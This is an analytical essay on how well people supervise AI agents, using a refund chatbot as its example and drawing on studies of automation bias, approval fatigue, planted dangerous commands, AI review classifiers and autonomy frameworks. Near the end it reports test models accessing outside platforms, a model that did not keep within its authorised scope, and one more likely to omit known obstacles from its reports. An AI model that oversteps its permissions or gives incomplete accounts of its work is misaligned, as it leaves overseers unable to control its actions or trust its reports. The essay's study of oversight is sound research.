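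Containment doesn't show that the chatbot solved the problem, either. A customer who gives up counts as contained, unless the shop removes such cases. A shop can raise its rate by hiding the button for reaching a person, and version A might then have a higher rate than version C. The 80.8% that Stoianov and colleagues report for the bank's referral chatbot is also a containment rate. That chatbot only reads records, so its high rate doesn't mean that it takes many consequential actions alone.

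Klarna, a Swedish payments company, published some of the best-known figures of this kind. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff, resolved requests in under two minutes instead of 11, and cut repeat inquiries by 25%.

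In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, but it kept using the assistant. In November 2025, it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff.

The two-thirds and 700-staff figures measure how much work Klarna had automated, not which actions the assistant could take alone or who checked them. The fall in repeat inquiries is a better measure of quality, because customers with unsolved problems tend to write again, though some may give up. Klarna's change of course mainly concerned customers' access to human staff, which a company can improve by hiring more phone staff without having anyone review the assistant's decisions.

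### A small set of measures

A shop could describe its oversight of version C fairly well with a few figures it already has or could easily collect. Suppose version C proposes 400 refunds in a day, worth $8,000 in total. The 160 refunds of $20 or more, worth $5,000 in total, wait for the clerk's approval. Before the other 240 go out at noon the next day, she looks through 40 of them, worth $500 in total.

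| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Largest refund that can go out without approval | Just under $20 |
| Refunds that a person reviewed in time to stop them | 200 of 400, or 69% by value |
| Time in which staff can stop an unapproved refund | Until noon the next day |
| Other claims that version C handed to staff on its own initiative | 30 |
| Running conversations that staff interrupted | 5 |
| Reviewed refunds that the clerk changed or rejected | 6 of 200 |
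| Changes to the policy, prompt or model since the last test | 2, both approved by staff |

An inspector could read the limit and the time to intervene from the software, but the other measures have to come from records of use. It's useful to give the share of refunds reviewed by value as well as by number, because the clerk checks only half of the refunds but more than two-thirds of the money. For version D, the last row would also have to include the number of notes in the memory store, most of which nobody has approved.

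I wouldn't combine these measures into one score, because a shop where nobody looks at refunds could then make up for it by giving staff a whole week to stop them. The containment rate can go beside these measures to show how often customers reach a person.

The clerk's figure of 6 changes in 200 reviews is the hardest to interpret. Version C may be right 97% of the time, or the clerk may be missing most of its mistakes. To tell which, the shop would need to know how many of the 200 refunds were wrong when they reached her.

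## Do human supervisors catch the errors?

The clerk's 6 changes in 200 reviews give an approval rate of 97%, which depends on version C's accuracy as well as her own. The approval rate is

A = 1 − e × d − (1 − e) × f

where e is the share of refunds that are wrong, d is the share of wrong ones she catches, and f is the share of correct ones she rejects by mistake. If f is 0, an error rate of 3% with perfect detection gives 97%. So does an error rate of 20% with 15% detection, but then 34 of the 40 bad refunds get past her. If version C made no errors at all and she wrongly rejected 3% of its refunds, the rate would again be 97%. The shop's records show that a person reviewed 200 refunds, but they don't show d.

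### What the clerk needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They propose that a supervisor is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The clerk has it if her rejection stops the payment, but not if the refund tool pays after ten minutes whatever she clicks, or if her manager reinstates every refund she rejects. Sterz and colleagues call such ineffective choices "pseudo-options".

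A supervisor has epistemic access if she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. To judge a refund, she needs to see the order, the photo, the policy and the customer's earlier claims. A screen that reads "Refund $38 for damaged lamp?" above two buttons doesn't give her enough information to decide. She doesn't need to know how the language model works, as long as she can tell whether the refund is right.

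Self-control means the supervisor can choose any available action and carry it out, which includes keeping her attention on the work. Few people could read the last 20 of a day's 160 refunds as carefully as the first 20.

Finally, she has to want to prevent bad refunds, while giving fair weight to the customers' interests. A bonus for every refund she clears would work against this. A rule that she must write a report whenever she overrules the chatbot might too, because she may then approve doubtful refunds to avoid writing one. Sterz and colleagues also mention the opposite problem, in which people override correct outputs to feel needed.

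These conditions help a shop find reasons why its oversight would fail, but they can't establish that it works. How much power or knowledge is enough depends on the setting, and Sterz and colleagues leave the amount open. They do conclude that someone is morally responsible for the outcome if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, but not if they lack any of the three. People seem to sense this. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), supervisors without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and a drone crash than supervisors with a meaningful choice.

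### Automation bias

Even a well-informed supervisor may accept a machine's suggestion too readily, a tendency researchers call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but the researchers had made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. The table compares the radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was right and when it was wrong.

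| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The radiologists were responding to invented advice in a test, so these percentages don't apply to a hospital or a shop.

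Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which contained deliberate errors for one of the two groups. About 70% of the physicians consulted the suggestions, and the group whose suggestions contained errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

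Part of the explanation may be that a suggestion directs people's attention to whatever agrees with it. If version C's screen shows "damaged in transit", the clerk may look at the photo for a crack and never check whether the lamp is the one that was ordered. Sterz and colleagues mention that it might help to show people the machine's output only after they have formed their own view. But the clerk would then do the whole job herself, so the shop would save little of her time.

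### Rare errors and repeated prompts

A reliable chatbot makes it harder for the clerk to stay attentive. If version C wrongly pays 1 refund in 200, a clerk who reviews 160 a day will see no bad refunds on about 45% of days. Because careful checking often finds nothing, it is partly rational for her to turn her attention elsewhere. Sterz and colleagues cite earlier research that calls the result "learned carelessness".

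Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how people react to a single dangerous request among routine ones. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do programming work with Claude Code, which asked them to approve its commands. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. About 17% blocked it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

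That decline is consistent with both a loss of vigilance and approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention because they have had to approve so much. The test can't separate the two because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers who had already clicked through 50 requests may also have been hastier to begin with. None of the testers was working on their own project, so a mistake had no consequences for them. A clerk who is responsible for the shop's money might do better than 13.6%.

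In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 programmers over a longer period as they repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the reviewers' first reviews to their latest. The changes had not become shorter, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation. But they didn't measure the code's quality directly, and if the agents improved, reviewers had good reason to approve more and comment less.

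In a preliminary study of 12 users, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users could describe lapses in their oversight of agents afterwards but might not notice them as they happened. Asking the clerk whether she reads every refund is therefore a poor way to find out whether she does.

### What approval rates show

Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of approval requests. By August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%. Anthropic treats this high rate as a sign that many people click by reflex, though it grants that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. By the formula for A, the rate alone can't show whether users catch errors. The planted command is better evidence because it measures detection directly.

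Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This may be because plans are easier to judge than commands, or because users want the work done another way, so a rejection doesn't always mean they caught an error.

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when short of time, so repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline as easily as trust.

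Some requests also give people too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and found that problems with users' review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports users had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the file can contain any instructions. A clerk who sees only an order number and an amount has much the same problem.

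Even people who try to check an agent's work may miss its errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer that the user had not corrected. In another task, the agent logged that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant read the log and believed it, although the cart in the browser held two.

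Supervision can also work. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative web designs such as hidden terms, people were less likely to fall for them in 14 of 16 tasks when supervising an agent. They often stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. But they watched the agent's path so closely that they noticed less of the rest of the page, and they found the work more tiring.

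### Do people and AI do better together?

Supervisors can do harm by overruling correct decisions, and studies of detection leave this out. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked at the net effect by combining 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023.

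They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (g = −0.23, or about a quarter of a standard deviation).

| Combination compared with the better of the two alone | g | 95% confidence interval |
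|---|---|---|
| All tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing among set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Tasks at which people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Tasks at which AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Tasks that involved creating content were a possible exception. The gain on these tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between them and decision tasks was statistically significant. The clearest exception was tasks at which people outperformed the AI. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people got 81% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In an experiment with the same design on detecting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the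 machine.

Their later analysis confirms the main result for newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine experiments on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). They did worse than the better of the two working alone, by a wider margin than before (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed that comparison. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That finding is exploratory, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work themselves.

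*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76% on diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

Approving refunds is a decision task, and over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis had a person make the final decision, as the clerk does. Suppose version C gets 30 of 1,000 refunds wrong. The clerk catches half of those but wrongly rejects 2% of the 970 correct ones, or about 19, so the shop ends up with about 34 wrong decisions instead of 30. The shop may still prefer her mistakes to version C's, since a customer can contest a rejection more easily than the shop can recover a payment. The experiments mostly measured average performance,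 so they are weak evidence about a supervisor whose main purpose is to stop a few very serious errors.

### Green's criticism and the reply

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveyed 40 such policies. He argued that they take for granted that people can oversee algorithms, when the evidence suggests that they can't. In his view, the policies also do harm, because a nominal supervisor makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets the agency and the vendor escape accountability. In *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm*, Green and Kak (2021) point out the irony that institutions adopt algorithms to make up for human deficiencies and then ask humans to oversee them.

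A shop could make the same mistake. It might buy version C because its staff make too many errors, then have a clerk approve the refunds and tell customers that a person checks every one. If a bad refund went through, the manager would blame the clerk.

Green would replace this with institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show empirical support for any human oversight it proposes. It could go ahead only after the public had reviewed and approved those justifications democratically. Democratic review doesn't apply to a shop, but the shop can still ask for evidence that its clerk catches errors before relying on her.

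The usual reply is that the evidence counts only against badly designed oversight. Sterz and colleagues accept that results are mixed, but cite cases in which operators did find a machine's errors, and list changes to training, screens and working conditions that should help. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that the job should be stimulating and meaningful and leave the supervisor some autonomy. These proposals are sensible, but most are inferred from other kinds of work, and the reply succeeds only if a redesign makes people catch more errors.

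### Fewer checks and clearer explanations

The obvious way to reduce fatigue is to send supervisors fewer approval requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Code made 84% fewer requests when it could act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage. Sandboxing works for code but not for refunds, which have to take effect outside the sandbox. The shop could still reduce requests by letting very small refunds through without approval.

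In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people make better decisions when they get fewer approval requests. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group reviewed every action. A second group reviewed only ten actions picked out by an AI model, including all seven that overreached. People in a third group first set their own rules to allow, ask about or forbid each kind of action.

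People asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. Those who saw only the ten selected actions blocked 53.9%, so they saved time but were no better at refusing. People who set their own rules blocked the least, about 20 percentage points below those asked to approve every action. They mostly chose "ask", then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

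In the group with selected requests, seven out of ten were overreaching, so rarity can't explain why people still approved 46% of the overreaching ones. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, because an action can exceed the request and still be welcome. More than 80% of the group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but 43% also let it read private messages. A shop that sends its clerk only the suspicious refunds therefore shouldn't assume she will reject the bad ones.

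The evidence on AI explanations is similarly mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they made no significant difference. The 2026 one found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave explanations, but reported no such link when the comparison was with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

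Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display that listed the requirements of a task, marked whether the agent had met each one, stated the agent's assumptions and linked all of these to the evidence. Twelve people each judged four results with the new display and four with the old one, and half of the results were wrong. They judged 37 of 48 correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the old, which is not a meaningful difference in such a small study. They found errors faster with the new display, but when they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old one. The display took its check marks from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the user saw a green tick beside it. A refund screen that shows the photo and the order history would avoid this problem, because neither comes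 from version C.

### Review by a second AI system

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most requests for approval with a classifier, a second AI model that reviews the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89%, and its success rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked 6 that it had let through.

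By the same figures, adding a human reviewer after the classifier would have helped little. People caught 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or 5%, so together they would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been hard for people too, so a company can't treat the classifier and a human reviewer as two independent chances to catch an error.

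The classifier did less well on real mistakes. Anthropic's engineering post reports that it missed 17% of 52 actions where Claude went beyond what an employee wanted, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history. An AI reviewer of refunds could treat a clerk's note to "sort this customer out" as approval for a refund of any amount.

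Anthropic sells both the agent and the classifier, and it published these results to justify making auto mode the default. It also warns that the classifier is no substitute for careful human review when the stakes are high. The comparison with careless approval is still hard to dismiss, because a gap of 800 to 6 is large enough to remain even if the test was quite biased.

### Planted test errors

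Sterz and colleagues recommend showing supervisors examples of a system's errors in training, because practice can help them recognise real ones. The shop can also plant errors to measure how well the clerk catches them, which is the evidence Green asks for. It would slip wrong refunds into her queue and make sure no money moves if she approves one, just as nothing dangerous ran in the Claude Code test.

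Suppose the shop plants 20 wrong refunds over a month and she rejects 8. Her detection rate d is then about 40%. On the day when she changed 6 of 200 refunds, and assuming that all 6 really were wrong, the estimated number of bad refunds is

6 / 0.40 = 15

so about 9 got past her. The estimate depends on planted errors being as hard to spot as real ones, and a clerk who knows about the tests may read more carefully than she otherwise would. That would be welcome if it lasted, but Anthropic's test used one planted command per person and can't show whether regular planting keeps people alert. Twenty refunds are also a small sample. With 8 caught out of 20, her true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 22% and 61%, which would put the number of bad refunds that day between about 10 and 27.

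## How much human oversight should remain?

Once the shop has a rough estimate of how many errors its clerk catches, it can work out which refunds are worth her time. But some reasons for keeping her involved have little to do with how many errors she catches, so the shop also has to decide why it wants her involved.

### Why companies keep people involved, and why they remove them

The most obvious reason to keep human oversight is to prevent harm. If the clerk rejects a wrong refund, the money never leaves the shop. She can also correct errors later, for example by noticing that ten customers have had the same problem and getting the policy page rewritten. A third reason is accountability. Her manager can ask her why she paid a claim and expect an answer, whereas version C can only generate more text in reply. Finally, a customer may want somebody with authority to review a claim that version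 C has refused.

To prevent a bad payment, the clerk must see it before it goes out. She can review a refused claim for the first time after the customer complains, but she must have the power to reverse the refusal, and she should look at the photo and the order herself. A shop could provide either safeguard without the other, for example by dropping all advance approval but still giving every customer a proper appeal.

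Reducing her part would save money and time. At three minutes a refund and $30 an hour, each review costs $1.50, so checking 400 refunds a day costs $600. Reviews also make customers wait longer for their money. Reducing her part could also make decisions more consistent, because two clerks may treat a missing box differently, and the same clerk may treat it differently from day to day. A rule in ordinary code would treat every missing box alike, but a language model can handle the same task differently from one run to the next.

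The reviews may also catch very little. In Anthropic's test, fewer than 14% of testers blocked the dangerous planted command. A shop whose clerk did no better would be paying $600 a day mainly to be able to say that a person had approved each refund.

### When a review pays for itself

Let p be the chance that a decision is wrong, d the share of errors that reviewers catch, L the loss from an error, and c the cost of a review. A review before the action pays when

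p × d × L > c

Suppose 2% of version C's refunds are wrong, the clerk catches 60% of the wrong ones, and a review costs $1.50. If a mistake would lose the shop $40, a review saves on average 0.02 × 0.60 × $40 = $0.48, which is less than it costs. If a mistake would lose $400, a review saves $4.80 and is worth doing. The break-even point is

L = c / (p × d) = $1.50 / 0.012 = $125

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's escalation threshold is the special case in which the clerk catches every error (d = 100%), which makes the break-even loss $75. If the clerk caught only 13.6% of errors, the break-even loss would be about $551. A shop that overestimates its clerk will therefore review many refunds at a loss and believe those refunds are safer than they are.

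The chance of error matters as much as the amount. For the customer who reported damage on five of six orders, p might be 30%, and reviewing a $40 refund would then save $7.20. So the shop would do better to review large refunds and suspicious small ones than to set a flat limit, such as requiring approval for everything over $125.

Clerks also reject some correct refunds. If f is the share of correct refunds that she rejects and m is the cost of each such mistake, the condition becomes

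p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × m

If f is 2% and m is $10, to cover a second conversation and an annoyed customer, the right-hand side rises from $1.50 to about $1.70 and the break-even loss from $125 to about $141. The change is small because a wrongly rejected customer can write again. If the clerk were reviewing urgent payments to people who had lost their bank cards abroad, m might exceed anything the reviews saved.

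### Before or after the action?

The shop could also pay at once and have the clerk check later. A later review can recover only part of the loss. Let r be the recoverable share. Checking afterwards then saves p × d × r × L, and checking beforehand saves more by

p × d × (1 − r) × L

But checking first makes the customer wait, and suppose that delay costs the shop $1 in goodwill and extra messages. If a $400 refund is paid as store credit, which staff can cancel until the customer spends it, r might be 90%. The advantage of checking first is then only $0.48, less than the cost of the delay, so the clerk should check afterwards. If the refund goes to a bank account from which the shop can't recover it, r is close to 0 and the advantage is about $4.80, so she should check first.

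People can therefore review a reversible action after it happens, but they should still review it. Developers can also make an action more reversible, which often costs less than adding reviewers. For example, holding version C's payments overnight lets the clerk check them before they go out instead of afterward.

Whether somebody can undo an action depends heavily on the setting. *Separating Capability from Permission*, a 2026 paper by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, contrasts a coding agent with an agent that generates and executes control commands for an industrial chemical process. Both agents write instructions for a machine. The coding agent commits its changes to a source-control repository, so programmers can restore the earlier version, but nobody can restore the earlier state of a chemical reaction.

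Developers can give a model a similar instruction in its prompt. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI suggests telling the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working, but to check in before irreversible or destructive actions. This spares people many trivial questions. However, the model then has to decide what counts as irreversible, and it might classify a refund as reversible because the shop could in theory ask for the money back. For tools that make payments, developers can avoid this problem by requiring approval every time.

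### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares averages, which are a good guide only when the shop can survive a bad result. Suppose each action by version C had a one-in-a-million chance of leaking every customer's card details, which would cost the shop $2 million. A review that caught 60% of such errors would save $1.20 per action on average, so a shop following the rule would skip the review if it cost $1.50. But a small shop might not survive the leak, however much it had saved by skipping reviews. The $1.20 is also little more than a guess, because nobody could measure a one-in-a-million chance from a few months of records.

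For some harms, no value of L makes much sense. If a chatbot tells a person with chest pain to wait until Monday, she may die. Public authorities put a money value on lives when they decide which roads to improve, so such calculations can be appropriate. But the person with chest pain hasn't agreed to trade her safety against the clinic's staffing costs.

The rule also treats each decision separately, whereas a chatbot can repeat one mistake across thousands of customers. Suppose a faulty price list makes version C overpay every refund by $5. The shop doesn't know about the fault and still assumes an error rate of 2%, so a review appears to save only 0.02 × 0.60 × $5 = $0.06. Meanwhile it loses $2,000 a day on 400 refunds. If the clerk checked ten refunds a day against the original receipts, at a cost of $15, and had a 60% chance of spotting the fault in each, her chance of missing it in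 all ten would be

0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000. She might do much worse if the receipts also came from the faulty price list, because she would then miss it for the same reason every time. Still, a small random sample can be worth far more than the rule implies, since each review also tells the shop something about the refunds that nobody looked at.

The rule doesn't specify whose loss L is. When version C wrongly refuses a $400 refund, the customer loses $400 and the shop keeps it. If the shop counted only its own losses, it would have no reason to review refusals. Counting the customer's loss fixes this, but a right to contest a decision goes further. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects for them. Even where an exception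 for contracts or consent applies, they can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A bank can't refuse a review on the grounds that it costs more than it saves. Refusing a loan is significant enough to qualify, but refusing a $38 refund probably isn't.

A company may still have this duty even if a clerk simply approves every automated result. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to lend.

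Some organisations use a checklist to keep such considerations from being hidden by an average. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including how reversible its actions are, how many people a failure could affect and how long it keeps memories. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest risk tier, even if its other eleven scores are 1s and its average, about 1.17, would suggest low risk.

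The method avoids hiding a serious risk, but it can score small and large risks the same. ARC gives a 3 for authority to execute full transactions and another 3 for harm that could reach the public. Version C would probably get both, despite its $50 limit, and so would an agent that could pay out $5 million. Most chatbots that make payments to customers would end up in the top tier, so the shop would still need something like the review rule to decide which ones the clerk should review first.

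### Should anybody build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that some human oversight should always remain. They rank systems by how much the model controls the program around it. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the output determines which branch the program takes, which tools it calls, and whether it continues for another step. They define full autonomy as the highest level, where the model writes and runs new code beyond the limits that people set in advance.

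The researchers argue that risks to people grow as users give up more control. A model that only writes text can give a wrong answer, but a model that controls other systems can turn that answer into a series of actions. It may also carry private data from one system to another. The researchers accept that agents have benefits, but they think people can get many of these from systems at lower levels of autonomy, which leave somebody able to intervene. They think the remaining benefits of full autonomy don't justify the extra danger. In one of their examples, American computers falsely reported a large Soviet missile attack in 1980, and people averted a possible disaster by checking the report against other warning systems.

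One reply is that human involvement doesn't always reduce risk. Feng and colleagues suggest that when information is too complex for users to understand, involving them may introduce errors the agent would have avoided. Meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues give this some support, since people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two performed better alone. But average performance is weak evidence about rare disasters, and the people in the missile example had independent evidence about whether the machine was right, which many supervisors lack.

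Another reply is that full autonomy may be safe in a closed environment. Feng and colleagues think the risks of fully autonomous agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they accept that careful development may be justified in a simulation or sandbox that can't affect the outside world. That depends on the environment staying closed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed a series of security incidents in which test versions of their technology accessed outside platforms online. OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

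The most serious difficulty is that control over the program is only one source of risk. Version C without a clerk pays refunds of up to $50 and can't write code. A second system can write and run any code on a company's servers, but an employee must approve each step and always clicks "yes". Under Mitchell and colleagues' definition, the second system isn't fully autonomous because it has a working approval step, but it could do far more damage than the first. A ban on the top level of their scale would miss some dangerous systems like this. If lawmakers instead banned every agent that runs without a user's involvement, they would also ban some harmless ones, such as a program that sorts a shop's incoming mail overnight.

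The case against full autonomy is strongest for agents with open-ended powers whose actions people can't easily stop or undo. It gives the shop a good reason never to let version C rewrite its own payment limit, but little reason to keep a clerk assigned to $38 refunds.

### Three ways to set the limit

Even if people agree that a chatbot should have some autonomy, they may disagree about who should decide how much, and on what evidence.

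A company can let the chatbot *earn autonomy* by proving reliable, as it would a new employee. For the first month, the clerk approves every refund. If version C does well, refunds under $20 go out without her approval, and later those under $50. If it starts making mistakes, she goes back to approving those refunds.

The evidence for such a promotion takes some time to collect. If version C has a true error rate of p, its chance of getting n refunds right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, assuming that errors are independent. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the shop needs an unbroken run long enough that

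0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which takes 299 refunds. To show a rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995. These figures assume that the clerk would have noticed every error. If she catches only 60%, the shop needs 498 apparently perfect refunds, instead of 299, to support the 1% claim. At 400 refunds a day, the shop could collect any of these samples in about a week. But a chatbot that handles ten unusual insurance claims a month would need more than two years to reach 299.

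A good record also applies only to the kind of work that produced it. Success with $20 refunds is weak evidence about $2,000 ones, which may attract more determined fraud. Like earlier test results, the record loses much of its value when the shop replaces or retrains the model, because the new version may behave differently. And no company can rely on a track record to decide whether a chatbot should take catastrophic risks, because it would have to let the chatbot take those risks to build the record.

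Zheng and colleagues rate how much autonomy a system is permitted, from A1 to A5, separately from its capability, which they rate from C1 to C5.

| Allowed level | What people do | What the system may do |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Carry out the work | Run a bounded task when somebody calls it |
| A2 | Give instructions and decide | Recommend, but not act |
| A3 | Supervise | Act, if a person approves, the action is reversible or a safeguard limits the harm |
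| A4 | Set goals and constraints | Complete whole jobs, including irreversible actions, without approval of each step |
| A5 | Set policies | Make and carry out decisions within those policies |

A system's capability determines the highest autonomy level it can be given. A system rated C3, which can plan and call tools to complete tasks that people define, can't go above A3. Reviewers then assess the risk at a given level and choose a lower one if the risk is unacceptable. If it is unacceptable even at A1, the organisation should redesign the system before deploying it. An agent should never operate above the level of accountability that the organisation is prepared to accept. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

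Version C is probably C3, so the shop could allow it at most A3. With the clerk's approval, it clearly fits A3. Without her approval it might still fit, because the $50 limit and an overnight hold would count as safeguards. The framework also helps the shop find the cause of a failure. At A3, a bad refund is an unwanted action that a supervisor may be able to reverse. At A4, people no longer watch the steps, so failures more often result from a badly specified goal or limit, and the shop should question whoever wrote it.

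The framework's weak point is the word "accept", because the organisation judges its own tolerance for risk while customers bear some of the harm. A reckless company could accept a lot of accountability on paper, then go bankrupt when the claims arrive. The framework also comes from a large company with trained risk advisers and an established review process. It might work less well in a shop where the manager who wants the chatbot also approves it.

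A permission also has little effect unless the model respects it or the software enforces it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the model in September 2026 after tests found that it did not reliably keep within its authorised scope. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that the new model performed much like the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. A clerk who relies on the chatbot's own report could miss those obstacles. Writing the $50 limit into the refund tool's code at least prevents a model that ignores its instructions from exceeding it.

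Feng and colleagues propose that a third party, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, issue *autonomy certificates* for agents. A certificate would state the highest of the paper's five autonomy levels, from user as operator to user as observer, at which an agent may operate with a particular model, prompts and tools in a particular environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The third party would run its own private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for a better agent or a better case. Other developers, and even other agents, could read the certificate before connecting to the agent.

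This would help a shop that buys its chatbot from a vendor and can't inspect it. If the certificate covers level 4 and the vendor adds a tool for changing customer records, the certificate lapses until the vendor renews it, though renewal might be quick for a minor update. For version D, the shop and the certifier would have to agree on whether each monthly retraining counted as a change. If so, the vendor might have to renew the certificate every month; otherwise, the certificate might describe an earlier model than the one in use.

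An autonomy certificate doesn't guarantee that an agent is safe. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can do something dangerous after one simple approval may be about as risky as one that can do it alone. They also leave open how to keep people from approving actions without reviewing them, and how to stop a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its user's, from exploiting a user who has stopped paying attention. If developers pay the certifiers and can choose among them, the certifiers will have an incentive to be lenient.

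| Proposal | What sets the limit | Who decides | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned autonomy | A record of reliable work | The company using the chatbot | After errors, or a change of model or task |
| Permission limits (Zheng and colleagues) | The risk and accountability an organisation accepts | Reviewers inside the organisation | When the system, its use or the organisation's readiness changes |
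| Autonomy certificates (Feng and colleagues) | The level that outside tests confirm | A third party | When the agent's specifications or environment change |

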